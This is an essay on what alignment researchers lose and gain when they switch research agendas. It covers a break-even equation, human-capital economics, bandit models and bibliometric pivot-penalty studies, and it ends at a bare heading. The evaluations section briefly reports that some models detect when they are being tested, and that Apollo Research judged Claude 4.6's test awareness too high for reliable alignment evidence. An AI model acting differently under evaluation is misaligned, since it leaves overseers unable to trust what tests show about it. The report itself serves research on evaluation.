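# The cost of changing alignment research agendas: switching costs, ramp-up time and how to estimate them

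## What a researcher loses and gains by changing alignment agenda

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and run them intend. A full definition also covers a system's goals and values, but most current research deals only with behaviour because scientists know so little about what goals, if any, today's systems have, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out that people in the field often disagree about which object they are trying to align.

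The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes alignment as a scientific problem that is still open. Researchers work on it through separate agendas, each a sustained line of work with its own problem, methods and theory of how success would make AI safer. Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, lists dozens of these agendas.

Researchers, and sometimes whole teams, switch agendas, perhaps because the old one has stalled or a different one looks more likely to help. For a while afterwards they produce less, and some of what they had built up stops being useful. If switching loses only a few weeks of work, a researcher can move to whichever agenda currently looks best, but only a much better agenda justifies losing years.

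### Four agendas and the skills they demand

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into components, guess what each one does, and test the guess. One tool for the first step is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits the network's internal activity into many components, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each has a meaning people can understand. In the other approach, researchers start with a concept, such as deception, and search the network for whatever corresponds to it. Both approaches involve quick, experimental work. *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Neel Nanda, 2025) advises newcomers to program a small transformer (the type of network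 behind modern language models) from scratch, and to aim for a new plot every few minutes when the experiments allow it.

People who work on evaluations build tests of what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a page from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the job as turning abstract concerns about alignment into measurable tasks. Much of the work is software engineering, because a test of an AI agent needs a secure environment for the agent to act in, a way to score it and a record of every run. The rest is judging whether laboratory results apply outside the laboratory, which has become harder now that some models can detect when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recounts that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw so much test awareness in Anthropic's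 Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task, a definition that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces to Bowman and colleagues in 2022. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges which gave the more true and useful information. It relies on the assumption that a true claim is easier to argue for convincingly than a false one. Some of the open problems are pure mathematics. For example, the proof supporting a recent version of debate relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the problem of showing that no faster algorithm will do, or finding a counterexample. Somebody trained in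 complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, could work on that without training a model.

The mathematical theory of agents is even further from experimental work. Researchers in this area try to define agency, optimisation and rational decision exactly, because they think any plan for aligning a very powerful system will need such definitions. One branch, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims for a theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and AI systems and makes it possible to state precisely what it means for two such agents to be aligned. This work requires mathematics and a good deal of philosophy, and there are few quick experiments for testing ideas.

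Some agendas are much further apart than others. A researcher who moves from interpretability to evaluations keeps their programming skills and familiarity with language models, while one who moves to the theory of agents keeps much less. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* reflects this in its layout, which sorts alignment questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It suggests that readers go straight to their own discipline.

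### Three losses and a possible gain

Here, a switch means that a researcher or team changes their main work from one agenda to another; a side project does not count. The frontier of a subfield is the point at which a researcher can produce results that its specialists find new and useful, and ramp-up time is how long a researcher takes to reach it after starting in the subfield. The switching cost is everything the researcher gives up or spends because of the switch, compared with being fully productive in the new agenda at once. This definition separates how good the new agenda is from how much the researcher must give up or spend to get there, which people tend to conflate. A simple equation can combine the two once its terms are described.

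**Time to the frontier.** Nanda's guide to interpretability advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving gradually towards more ambitious work. Serious projects therefore begin after up to two months, and reaching the frontier takes longer. These figures are rough advice from an experienced mentor, not measurements. They also describe a favourable case, since Nanda considers the field "unusually easy" to learn alone because teaching material is plentiful, experiments need little computing power, and results come back fast. The theory of agents lacks at least the fast results. But Nanda is writing for beginners, and a researcher from a neighbouring agenda can skip some of the steps.

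**Infrastructure can lose its use.** METR, another evaluation organisation, built Vivaria, a platform for running AI agents on test tasks, with a database of runs and tools for tagging and commenting on what the agents did. The platform's home page, *Vivaria*, now carries a notice that METR is moving its own work to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK institute, and winding down the development of new Vivaria features. Vivaria still runs, but it is no longer worth building on.

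Economists would call an evaluation platform specific capital, a term that covers skills, code, data and equipment worth more in one agenda than in any other. METR changed platforms but stayed in evaluations, so it could still use its knowledge of how to design a good task. If it had moved to proofs about debate instead, it would have had little use for either the old platform or the new one. General assets, such as computing hardware and the ability to write decent experimental code, are worth about as much in one empirical agenda as in another.

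**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down, including judgment about which problems to pursue and which results to trust. Researchers often call this judgment "taste". In *My research process*, Nanda describes it as the intuitions that guide a researcher when a decision has no obvious answer, such as which problem to take on, which odd result to investigate, or which experiment will convince others. Taste develops slowly because learning whether a research idea was good can take months, whereas an experiment may show within hours or days whether its design was sound. Nanda adds that taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring unhelpful habits.

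Adam Shai spent more than a decade in experimental neuroscience, recording the brain activity of rats to find out how it produces intelligent behaviour, before looking into how transformers work. In an interview with Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, Shai recalled having trusted an intuition for the mechanisms of intelligence and finding that it "seemed to be completely incorrect here". A researcher who doesn't notice this problem is worse off, and that may be fairly common, because in Nanda's experience people generally become convinced of research ideas well before they acquire correct intuitions. Someone who switches with a senior researcher's confidence and a junior researcher's judgment could lose more time than a beginner.

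Researchers who stay in the same agenda can lose some of their judgment too. A commenter in the forum discussion *Research is exploration* describes taste as losing value as the field advances, because each new result takes researchers a little further from the experience that formed their intuitions. If this is right, some of the judgment that researchers lose by switching would have become outdated anyway. How much depends on how well taste generalises, which the commenter leaves open.

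A researcher who changes agenda may bring an idea that the specialists lack. Paul Riechers, who co-founded the research organisation Simplex with Shai, came from theoretical physics and had worked on the limits of prediction, a subject that had nothing to do with neural networks at the time. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two subjects.

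Imagine a machine that moves between hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a running list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and revise it after every symbol. If η is the current list and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state while printing the symbol x, then the revised list is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

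where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. For one particular machine with three hidden states, plotting all the lists an observer can arrive at gives an intricate fractal inside a triangle. The physics implied that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol ought to carry the same fractal in its internal activity.

Shai and colleagues trained such a transformer and used ordinary linear regression to map its 64-dimensional internal activity onto the observer's probabilities. This revealed the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled which probabilities went with which input. For a second machine, the predicted shape appeared only when they combined all the layers of the network.

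An interpretability researcher who didn't know that area of physics would have had little reason to look for a fractal, so this is a clear example of the benefit. But the networks in the experiment learned from artificial data and were a long way from a commercial language model. Physicists who moved into interpretability and found nothing are also rarely interviewed about it, so this success shows that the gain can be real, but not how often it occurs.

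### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is one that cannot be recovered whichever option is chosen, so it should not affect the choice. Suppose a team has spent two years writing a codebase for interpretability experiments and is considering a move to scalable oversight, where it would need three months to build a replacement. The two years are a sunk cost because they are gone whether or not the team moves. The three months should count in the decision because the team will spend them only if it moves.

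The old codebase is a reason to stay only to the extent that it would save work from now on. A tool that would save two weeks counts as two weeks, even if it took two years to write.

Apollo Research faced a small version of this choice when it considered replacing its own software for running evaluations, which it had spent a year developing, with Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* sets out the arguments on each side and does not list the year of past work as a reason to stay. The drawbacks it lists are all in the future: less control over design, a worse fit with Apollo's particular needs, slower delivery of new features, and possibly weeks of effort to move the existing tests across. In return, Apollo would get features that would have taken it months to build alone, and it expected the switch to be worth the effort.

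Apollo also ran a three-month trial before deciding. Any time the trial would take from other work was a cost of exploring the switch before it began, but that cost was sunk by the time Apollo decided. Much of the time was probably not lost, because Apollo built and ran real evaluations during those months.

### Changes of method, changes of agenda and moves from other fields

Apollo and METR both replaced their tools but kept their problem and their reasons for working on it, so they changed methods within an agenda. The move to pragmatic interpretability is harder to classify. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes researchers who apply lightweight interpretability tools to concrete safety problems and no longer pursue a complete account of the network. Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has also made this shift, as Rob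 Wiblin noted when introducing a 2025 interview. It changes the theory of how the work makes AI safer and, to some degree, the problem, but most of the skills carry over. The shift is therefore close to a switch by the definition above, though its switching cost is probably closer to that of a change of method.

A move from interpretability to scalable oversight is a switch without any doubt, and it is the case that matters most here.

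Some people come into alignment from another field, as Shai and Riechers did. Funders encourage this. In the first round of its Alignment Project, UK AISI chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Newcomers have to learn what the alignment problem is as well as a subfield, whereas someone who changes agenda within alignment already understands the problem. Newcomers also bring ideas from more distant fields. Evidence about them therefore probably overstates the ramp-up time of an experienced alignment researcher, and may also overstate the benefit of a fresh perspective. Evidence about changes of method understates the switching cost.

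Nobody appears to have directly measured what alignment researchers lose when they change agenda. Most of the available evidence concerns newcomers, changes of method, or other sciences. The nearest bibliometric studies track moves but don't measure the resulting losses. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) labels each computer scientist every year as working in AI, systems or theory, according to where most of their papers fall, and records a migration when the label changes. A researcher who went from interpretability to evaluations would most likely keep the label "AI", so the move would not be recorded. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measures how far authors' topics shift from one period to the next and finds them fairly stable, but it doesn't measure the months of reduced output during a shift.

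Coarse categories can also hide changes in what researchers work on. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares language-processing researchers who moved away from their field's own conferences with those who stayed. Under a standard classification, which puts about 74% of the papers under the single heading "Artificial Intelligence", the two groups' topics look almost equally stable. Under finer categories, the topics of those who moved had clearly changed more. Similarly, a database that puts interpretability and debate in the same category cannot be used to estimate what a researcher loses or gains by moving between them.

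The evidence on switching costs is indirect. Economists have modelled when it is worth abandoning one skill for another. Publication and patent records show how well scientists' work does after they change topic. Natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a new funding scheme or the destruction of a laboratory changed researchers' circumstances, help to separate the effect of a change from the traits of the people who choose to make it. Other studies examine knowledge that is hard to write down, and experiments test how well people predict how long learning will take them. The evidence from alignment itself consists of training programme records and teams' accounts of their own changes of direction. It is the most directly relevant evidence but also the least controlled.

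## A model of when a switch pays for itself

Most of the cost of a switch comes in the first months, while any benefit builds up gradually for as long as the researcher stays in the new agenda. The case for switching therefore depends on how long they will stay, as well as on how good the new agenda is and how much the switch costs.

### The equation

Take a researcher who is fully productive in their current agenda, and let one unit be the value of a month of that work. Value means progress towards safer AI, as best the researcher can judge it, and not the number of papers. Someone who stays produces 1 a month. Someone who moves produces, t months after the move,

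v[1 − (1 − s)e^(−t/τ)]

The value of a month of fully productive work in the new agenda is v. If v is 1.3, the researcher will eventually do 30% more good each month than in the old agenda. The transfer share, s, is the fraction of full productivity they have on the first day, which leaves a gap of 1 − s. The number e is about 2.718, and τ (tau) is the ramp-up constant, the time it takes the remaining gap to shrink by about 63%. If τ is 6 months, 37% of the original gap is left after six months and 14% after a year.

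To find out whether the move pays over a horizon of T months, add up the output in the new agenda, then subtract the T units the researcher would have produced by staying. Finally subtract K, the cost of rebuilding tools and data, in months of old output. This gives

net gain = (v − 1)T − v(1 − s)τ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) − K

The first term is what the researcher would gain if they were fully productive in the new agenda at once. The other two terms, output lost while learning and the cost of tools, make up the switching cost. If v is above 1, the first term keeps growing while the learning loss levels off at v(1 − s)τ as the gap closes, so the switch eventually produces a net gain. It never does if v is 1 or less.

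The break-even horizon is the T at which the net gain reaches zero. When this horizon is several times longer than τ, it is approximately [v(1 − s)τ + K]/(v − 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that v = 1.3, s = 0.3, τ = 6 months and K = 2. On the first day, the researcher works at 0.39 times their old rate. They return to their old rate after nearly seven months, but by then they are behind by 3.7 months of their old output. They break even at about 25 months. For the year and a half in between, their monthly output is higher than it would have been without the switch, but their total output is still lower. A manager who reviewed the move after one year would find a deficit of about three months, even if the move was a good one.

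| v | s | τ (months) | K | Break-even (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 6 | 2 | about 25 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 12 | 2 | about 42 |
| 1.3 | 0.6 | 6 | 2 | about 16 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 6 | 2 | about 66 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 6 | 2 | about 8 |

Slower learning delays the break-even point a lot, but v, which measures how much better the new agenda is than the old one, matters most. Switching to an agenda twice as good breaks even in eight months, while switching to one that is 10% better takes five and a half years, which may be longer than the agenda lasts.

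### Switching again and again

A researcher who switches repeatedly incurs the learning loss each time. If they spend L months in each agenda, the fraction of full output they lose is (1 − s)τ(1 − e^(−L/τ))/L. With s = 0.3 and τ = 6, and ignoring K, a researcher who switches every 12 months loses about 30% of full output, compared with about 12% for one who switches every 36 months.

To match a colleague who never moves, someone who switches every year has to work in agendas that are on average 1.43 times as valuable as the colleague's. Someone who moves every three years needs only 1.13 times. The yearly figure may be slightly too low, because it assumes that s is 0.3 at every move, and someone who leaves after 12 months hasn't quite finished learning what they would carry over. It could also be too high, if people learn new subfields faster after learning several.

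### What carries over

The two costs in the equation match those in the economist Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1994, first published in 1962), which counts the cost of training a worker as the output lost during training plus the direct spending on it. Becker also separates general training, which is useful in many firms, from specific training, which *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) describes as not transferable to outside firms. In a competitive labour market, firms won't pay for general training because they would have to raise wages by as much as the training raised the worker's productivity. Workers pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

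An alignment researcher's specific capital is tied to an agenda rather than a firm, so rival organisations can often use it too. If Becker is right, an employer has little reason to pay for learning that a rival could gain by hiring the researcher, so part of the cost of a switch will fall on the researcher or on a funder who doesn't mind where the researcher ends up working.

But skills are rarely all general or all specific. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) treat an occupation as a mixture of tasks, each useful in many occupations. Their simplest version has two kinds of task, analytical and manual. When a worker changes occupation, the share of skill they keep is 1 minus the difference between the two occupations' weights on analytical tasks. Someone who moves from an occupation with a weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75% of their skill.

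In *How general is human capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) measured real distances between occupations using surveys that asked German employees which of 19 tasks they performed. They compared 64 occupations by how far their tasks overlapped. Bakers and cooks were close together, while bankers and unskilled construction workers were furthest apart. They concluded that skills are more portable than economists had thought, and that as people gain experience, they move to occupations more similar to their last one.

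Their share differs slightly from s. It applies only to skill built up at work, and a switcher also brings general ability, so s may be somewhat higher. Their share also depends on everything the person has done before, not just the last job. In one of their examples, a worker spends a year in each of two occupations and then moves to a third, carrying over 20% of what they learned in the first and 80% of what they learned in the second. After two years of work, they start with one year's worth of relevant skill.

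In *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (2023), Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold object that this measure gives the same distance in both directions. Salespeople and professional negotiators use similar skills, but negotiators need more of them, so moving from sales to negotiation is harder than the reverse. They therefore measured the skills a worker has to learn separately from the skills a worker leaves unused, and followed Germans who had lost their jobs when their workplace closed.

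Workers who moved to occupations that mostly required new skills earned 8.9% less over the next fifteen years than before the closure, but within seven years they had caught up with what they would otherwise have earned. Workers whose new occupations mostly left their old skills unused earned 22.4% less and still hadn't caught up after fifteen years. Most of the gap between the groups remained after Neffke and colleagues reweighted them to make their members similar before the closure.

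Having too much skill for a job can be worse than having too little. An overskilled worker can be productive almost at once (a high s) in a job that makes poor use of their skills (a low v). For example, a complexity theorist who takes up evaluations might be useful within weeks and still do less good than before. So v depends on the person as well as the agenda, and a high s is not by itself a reason to move.

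In American data, loss doesn't seem to rise in a straight line with distance either. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2015) found that displaced workers lost less when their new occupation resembled the old one, but each further step in similarity helped less than the one before. If the same is true of research, avoiding a very distant move matters more than choosing the nearest of several close ones.

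### Why an expert may stay while a novice moves

The equation describes someone who is already fully productive. A beginner has less productivity to give up. If they would start with the same s and learn at the same speed in either agenda, then any v above 1 is enough to justify choosing the new one (ignoring K).

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a person who gets better at using a technology by learning its parameters. Switching to a new technology temporarily reduces that expertise, and a bigger leap reduces it more. A skilled person may stay with an old technology for good, while a less skilled one keeps switching and ends up ahead.

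*Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Karp and Lee, 2000) models a user who has to guess the best setting for a technology and whose output falls with the square of the error. Expected output is gⁿ(1 − u − w), where n is the grade of the technology and g is how many times better each grade is than the last. The user's uncertainty about the right setting, u, shrinks with practice, while w is random variation that practice can't remove. Moving up one grade changes the uncertainty from u to au + d, where a is the fraction of the old uncertainty that carries over and d is the new uncertainty that comes with an unfamiliar technology.

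Suppose g = 1.5, w = 0.3, a = 0.5 and d = 0.25. An expert with no uncertainty left produces 0.70 by staying. Moving up would give 1.5 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.3) = 0.675, so an expert who looks only at the current period stays. A novice whose uncertainty is 0.4 produces 0.30 by staying and 0.375 by moving, so the novice moves. After a period of practice, the novice does better by moving up again, and produces 0.81. The expert still produces 0.70 and, by the same reasoning, always will. Moving would give either of them a better technology and add new uncertainty, but it also halves the uncertainty the novice already had, and the expert had none to halve.

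The expert's decision is rational only if they are short-sighted. With the same numbers, an expert who moved would lose 0.025 in the first period and then produce about 0.85 in the second. Karp and Lee proved that people who care about the future switch at least as readily as those who do not, and that this kind of overtaking disappears once they are patient enough. A senior researcher who stays because their next paper would suffer is short-sighted in the same way as the expert. One who stays because they will retire, or because they expect the field to change completely, before the gains from moving outweigh the losses may be making the right decision. The two researchers have different values of T in the equation.

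### Choosing between agendas of unknown value

So far v has been a known number, but researchers mostly learn how good an agenda is by working in it. Mathematicians study this kind of choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines ("arms") with unknown payouts, can play only one at a time, and learns about an arm only by playing it.

If changing arms is free, the best strategy is always to play the arm with the highest Gittins index. An arm's index is defined for a player who has only that arm and may stop at any time to accept a fixed sum. The index is the smallest sum that would make them stop immediately, so it can be calculated without looking at the other arms.

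Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, proved that when switching arms has a cost, no index that scores each arm by itself gives the best choice in every case. This holds even if the cost is the same for every arm and the index can depend on which arm is in use. A player who might want to come back to the current arm should be more reluctant to leave it the higher the cost of returning. But whether they might want to come back depends on what the other arms could turn out to be like, so the current arm can't be scored by itself.

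The simplest case in their proof has two arms with known rewards. If switching costs c, and each month counts for a fraction ρ of the month before, the player should switch only if the new arm yields at least c(1 − ρ) more per month. With a cost of 7 months' output and ρ = 0.98, the new arm must yield at least 0.14 of a month's output more each month. If the two arms are identical, the player should stay with the one already in use.

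Their counterexample has two untested projects, each of which will either succeed and yield 1 in every period or fail and yield nothing. The current project has an 18% chance of success and the other has 54%. Switching costs 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, and one period of work shows whether a project succeeds. The player does slightly better by staying for one period to test the current project than by switching immediately, even though the other project is three times as likely to succeed. The test gives up little, and success would save the switching cost.

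Ranking alignment agendas from best to worst may help a newcomer choose one, but it isn't enough to decide whether researchers already at work should switch. Their best choice also depends on which agenda they work on now and how hard it would be to return to it.

Partial solutions exist. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* gives each project two scores, one for continuing with it and one for switching to it, which together partly determine the best policy. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013) studies a choice between a safe option and a risky one that improves with use and gets worse when neglected, much as skills do. In that model an index does work, and the best strategy is a stopping rule.

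### The value of waiting

When the value of a new agenda is uncertain, a researcher can also put off the decision. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out when a firm should enter or leave a market if the price of its product moves at random. The firm should wait to enter until the price is higher than its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry. Once in, it should accept some losses before it leaves. Between the two trigger prices, a firm stays in or out of the market as it was before, an effect known as hysteresis. Dixit found that even small sunk costs produce considerable hysteresis. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that real firms behave this way, contrary to the standard theory of investment.

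This is because a firm can't recover its entry cost once it has entered, while waiting leaves it free to enter later. Suppose a researcher plans to work for another 36 months, with s = 0.3, τ = 6 and K = 2 as before, and thinks v is equally likely to be 1.6 or 1.0. Switching now, at an average v of 1.3, has an expected net gain equal to 3.4 months of output on the old agenda. If the researcher waits three months for other people's results to show which value is right, and switches only if it is 1.6, the expected net gain rises to 5.6 months. Waiting is better than switching now as long as those results arrive within about ten months.

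Waiting helps only if the researcher can learn whether the agenda is worth pursuing without switching to it. If nobody else is testing the agenda, or if the only way to judge it is to try it, the researcher learns nothing by waiting and has less of the horizon left. A short trial, such as the three months that Apollo Research spent with Inspect, is often a better way to find out.

Hysteresis comes from future switching costs, though it can look like honouring sunk costs. Because of these future costs, a researcher working on interpretability and another working on scalable oversight can agree about the value of both agendas and each be right to stay where they are.

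### Weak points of the model

The model's biggest weakness is v, which is a judgment because progress in alignment has no agreed unit. People considering a switch are likely to overestimate it. One reason is that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose five other agendas are all as good as the researcher's own, so the true v is 1 for each, and the researcher's estimates of v are unbiased with a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest of the five estimates will average about 1.29. The researcher would then expect to break even in a little over two years, when in fact they never would. The overestimate grows with the number of agendas compared. Another reason is that a new agenda tends to be known for its early successes, while the researcher knows the old one's failures at first hand.

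The equation also holds both values constant. But the old agenda may be running out of good problems, which makes switching more attractive, or the new one may fill up with other researchers, which makes an extra person there less useful.

The model also assumes that the learning curve is exponential. It is reasonable to expect the curve to level off, since *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) notes that productivity growth on any single process is probably bounded, but it need not do so exponentially. In the technology model above, uncertainty falls quickly at first and then more slowly than an exponential would. If a researcher's gap closes in that way, and has shrunk by the same 63% after six months, the first example breaks even at about 31 months instead of 25. If they instead spend three months at their first-day level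 before they start to improve, it takes about 34 months. Penalties for changing topic, as measured from publication records, can show how large the losses are but are less informative about the shape of the curve.

Switching also takes other people's time. Becker lists the teaching that others provide among the costs of training, but the equation has no term for it. A mentor who is fully productive in the new agenda and gives up a tenth of their time for six months loses 0.6 months of work, worth nearly 0.8 months of the switcher's old output. In the first example, this loss adds between two and three months to the break-even horizon. The switcher has little reason to count this cost, but a team leader or funder should add it to K.

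All of these corrections except the decline of the old agenda make switching look worse, but the possibility of going back makes it look better. The equation assumes that the researcher stays for all T months however badly things go, when in practice they can leave. Suppose v is equally likely to be 2.0 or 0.6, which again averages 1.3. Over 36 months, a researcher committed to staying has an expected gain of 3.4 months. One who learns the true value after six months, and can return to the old agenda at full productivity, has an expected gain of 9.8 months.

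That is nearly three times as much, although the agenda's average value hasn't changed. This is a favourable case, because six months may not be long enough to judge an agenda and old skills fade. Still, a risky agenda can be worth trying when a safe one with the same average value is not, provided the researcher is willing to give it up. A failed attempt may also help colleagues, who can learn from an honest account of it without repeating the attempt.

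## Publication and patent records of researchers who change topic

Publication and patent databases show how often others cite the work of people who have moved away from their earlier topics, though they can't supply the transfer share or the ramp-up constant. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues used 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.72 million US patents from 1980 to 2015 to measure how impact changes with the distance moved. They found that impact falls steeply as the distance grows, and called this the pivot penalty.

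### Measuring a pivot

Pivot size measures how much the journals cited in a new paper differ from those its author cited in papers from the previous three years. Each set of references becomes a list of counts, one for each journal. Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 if they contain the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if they have no journals in common.

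Suppose a researcher's recent papers cite journal A four times and journal B three times, and their new paper cites B three times and journal C four times. Multiplying the counts for each journal and adding the products gives (4 × 0) + (3 × 3) + (0 × 4) = 9. Each list of counts has length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the similarity is 9/(5 × 5) = 0.36 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A coauthored paper gets the average of its authors' pivot sizes. For patents, the calculation uses technology codes instead of journals.

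Hill and colleagues give three examples from COVID-19 research in 2020. A researcher who had been modelling urban crime and then wrote a paper on forecasting the spread of the disease had a pivot size of 0.95. A vaccine researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza scored 0.51. A virologist who had already studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18.

Pivot size averages about 0.5 even when researchers stay within one of 22 broad fields, such as physics or economics, and about 0.7 when they enter a new one. A difference of 0.2 is therefore a useful yardstick for a change of field.

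### How large the penalty is

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% are in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The average citation rank also falls, from the 58th percentile to the 36th.

These figures leave out papers that never reached a journal. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and found that journals eventually published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots but only two-thirds of those with the largest. If an unpublished paper can't be a hit, the rate for the largest pivots drops by a further third, to about 1.5%. (The study's supplement puts this drop at two-thirds, which is actually the share that remains.)

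Larger pivots are associated with fewer hits in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields that have enough papers to check, and in 91.3% of 127 patent classes. This penalty has grown steeper over time in 88% of the fields and 76% of the patent classes. That may be because newcomers have more to learn than they did in 1970, or because journals and readers have become less receptive to outsiders. The trend alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

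### Comparing researchers with themselves

If weaker researchers make large pivots more often, large pivots will be associated with low impact even if pivoting does no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's papers with other papers by the same person, which removes any difference in ability that stays constant over a career.

The penalty shrank by 45% in a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, and by about a third in a sample from 2010 alone. The table converts several of their estimates into the percentage-point change in hit rate for a pivot 0.2 larger. The first three rows use the 2005 to 2010 sample, and the last uses a natural experiment with retracted papers, described below.

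| Comparison | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|
| Papers by any researchers | −1.5 points |
| Papers by the same researcher | −0.8 points |
| Papers by the same researcher in the same journal | −0.6 points |
| Researchers affected by a retraction, against similar researchers | −3.3 points |

Hill and colleagues estimate that entering a new field is associated with a 40% lower chance of writing a hit. That figure comes from comparing different people, so the second row is a better guide for one person deciding whether to move. Against a base rate of 5%, it implies that the chance of a hit falls by about a sixth, and the 2010 sample implies a fall of about a fifth.

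Even this comparison misses differences that change over time, so it can overstate the harm from pivoting. Someone who has run out of ideas may move for that reason, and their next papers might have been poor even without the move. Others write an occasional paper outside their area with less effort than they give to their main work.

The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty for changing topic grows with experience. In the simple comparison, each extra year of experience makes the penalty 1.6% steeper. Hill and colleagues call this small, but it adds up to about a third over a twenty-year career. When they compared researchers with themselves, in groups with similar recent output, the penalty was largest in the first three years of a career and smallest after ten, but these differences are within the margin of error.

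Two other studies suggest that senior researchers lose less by changing topic. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* also compares each researcher's work across different periods, and finds that papers from a period when the researcher was one standard deviation more specialised receive about 25.7% more citations. This advantage shrinks with experience, though specialising never becomes harmful. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, the most productive scientists switch topics less than average in their first twelve years and more than average after that.

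This seems to conflict with the models in which an expert has more to lose than a novice. But a senior scientist often has students and collaborators who can supply the missing expertise, and still gets credit for the joint paper in publication records. According to the second study, young scientists may switch often because their first topics were dull or too difficult, so low productivity would be a cause of switching rather than a result.

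### Retractions and failed replications

Hill and colleagues also used retractions as a natural experiment, because researchers who were building on a retracted paper may have to change direction.

The study covered 164,988 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers before its retraction but had not helped write it. The comparison group was 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had similar publication records. After the retraction, the affected researchers' pivot size rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper at least twice, pivot size rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

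The rise of 0.025 is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, not in percent, and is about an eighth of the increase associated with entering a new broad field. A fall of 0.4 percentage points takes a hit rate of 5% down to 4.6%, a relative drop of 8%.

The last row of the table shows the effect per unit of pivot, which is the fall in hits divided by the rise in pivot size. It is four times the figure from comparing researchers with themselves. The calculation assumes that a retraction damages later work only by making researchers pivot. That is doubtful, because the researchers have also lost a result they needed, and readers may have come to distrust the whole line of work.

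A smaller experiment gives more reason for doubt. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008, and 64 failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited a study that failed. Their pivot size rose by 0.014, while their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The same division implies that a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so this may be partly noise, but a failed replication would plausibly also hurt a researcher's later citations whether or not they changed topic.

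The experiments are good evidence that losing the basis of their work leads researchers to change topic and lowers their impact, but weaker evidence of how much of the drop in impact comes from changing topic. They also involve people who had to leave their topic, usually without having picked a better one, whereas an alignment researcher who plans a switch has at least chosen the new topic.

### The rush into COVID-19 research

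The pandemic attracted researchers to a new subject instead of driving them from an old one. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 COVID-19 papers from 2020. They scored each paper by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits, because the COVID-19 papers were too recent to have many citations.

The penalty appeared again. Researchers whose earlier work was closer to the new subject published in better journals. COVID-19 papers averaged 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, an increase of 28%, and had unusually many new collaborators. Papers with larger teams or new collaborators tended to have higher impact, but among both large and small teams, papers further from their authors' earlier work still did worse. A switcher who finds a partner in the new area can therefore expect to write better papers, though probably not as good as those of a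 similar team already working there.

However, larger pivots were associated with lower impact in only 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other research in 2020. Some of the exceptions are probably due to chance, since a field needed only 20 papers to be counted. Exceptions are also to be expected in a subject so new that specialists had only a short head start.

### Why distant work has less impact

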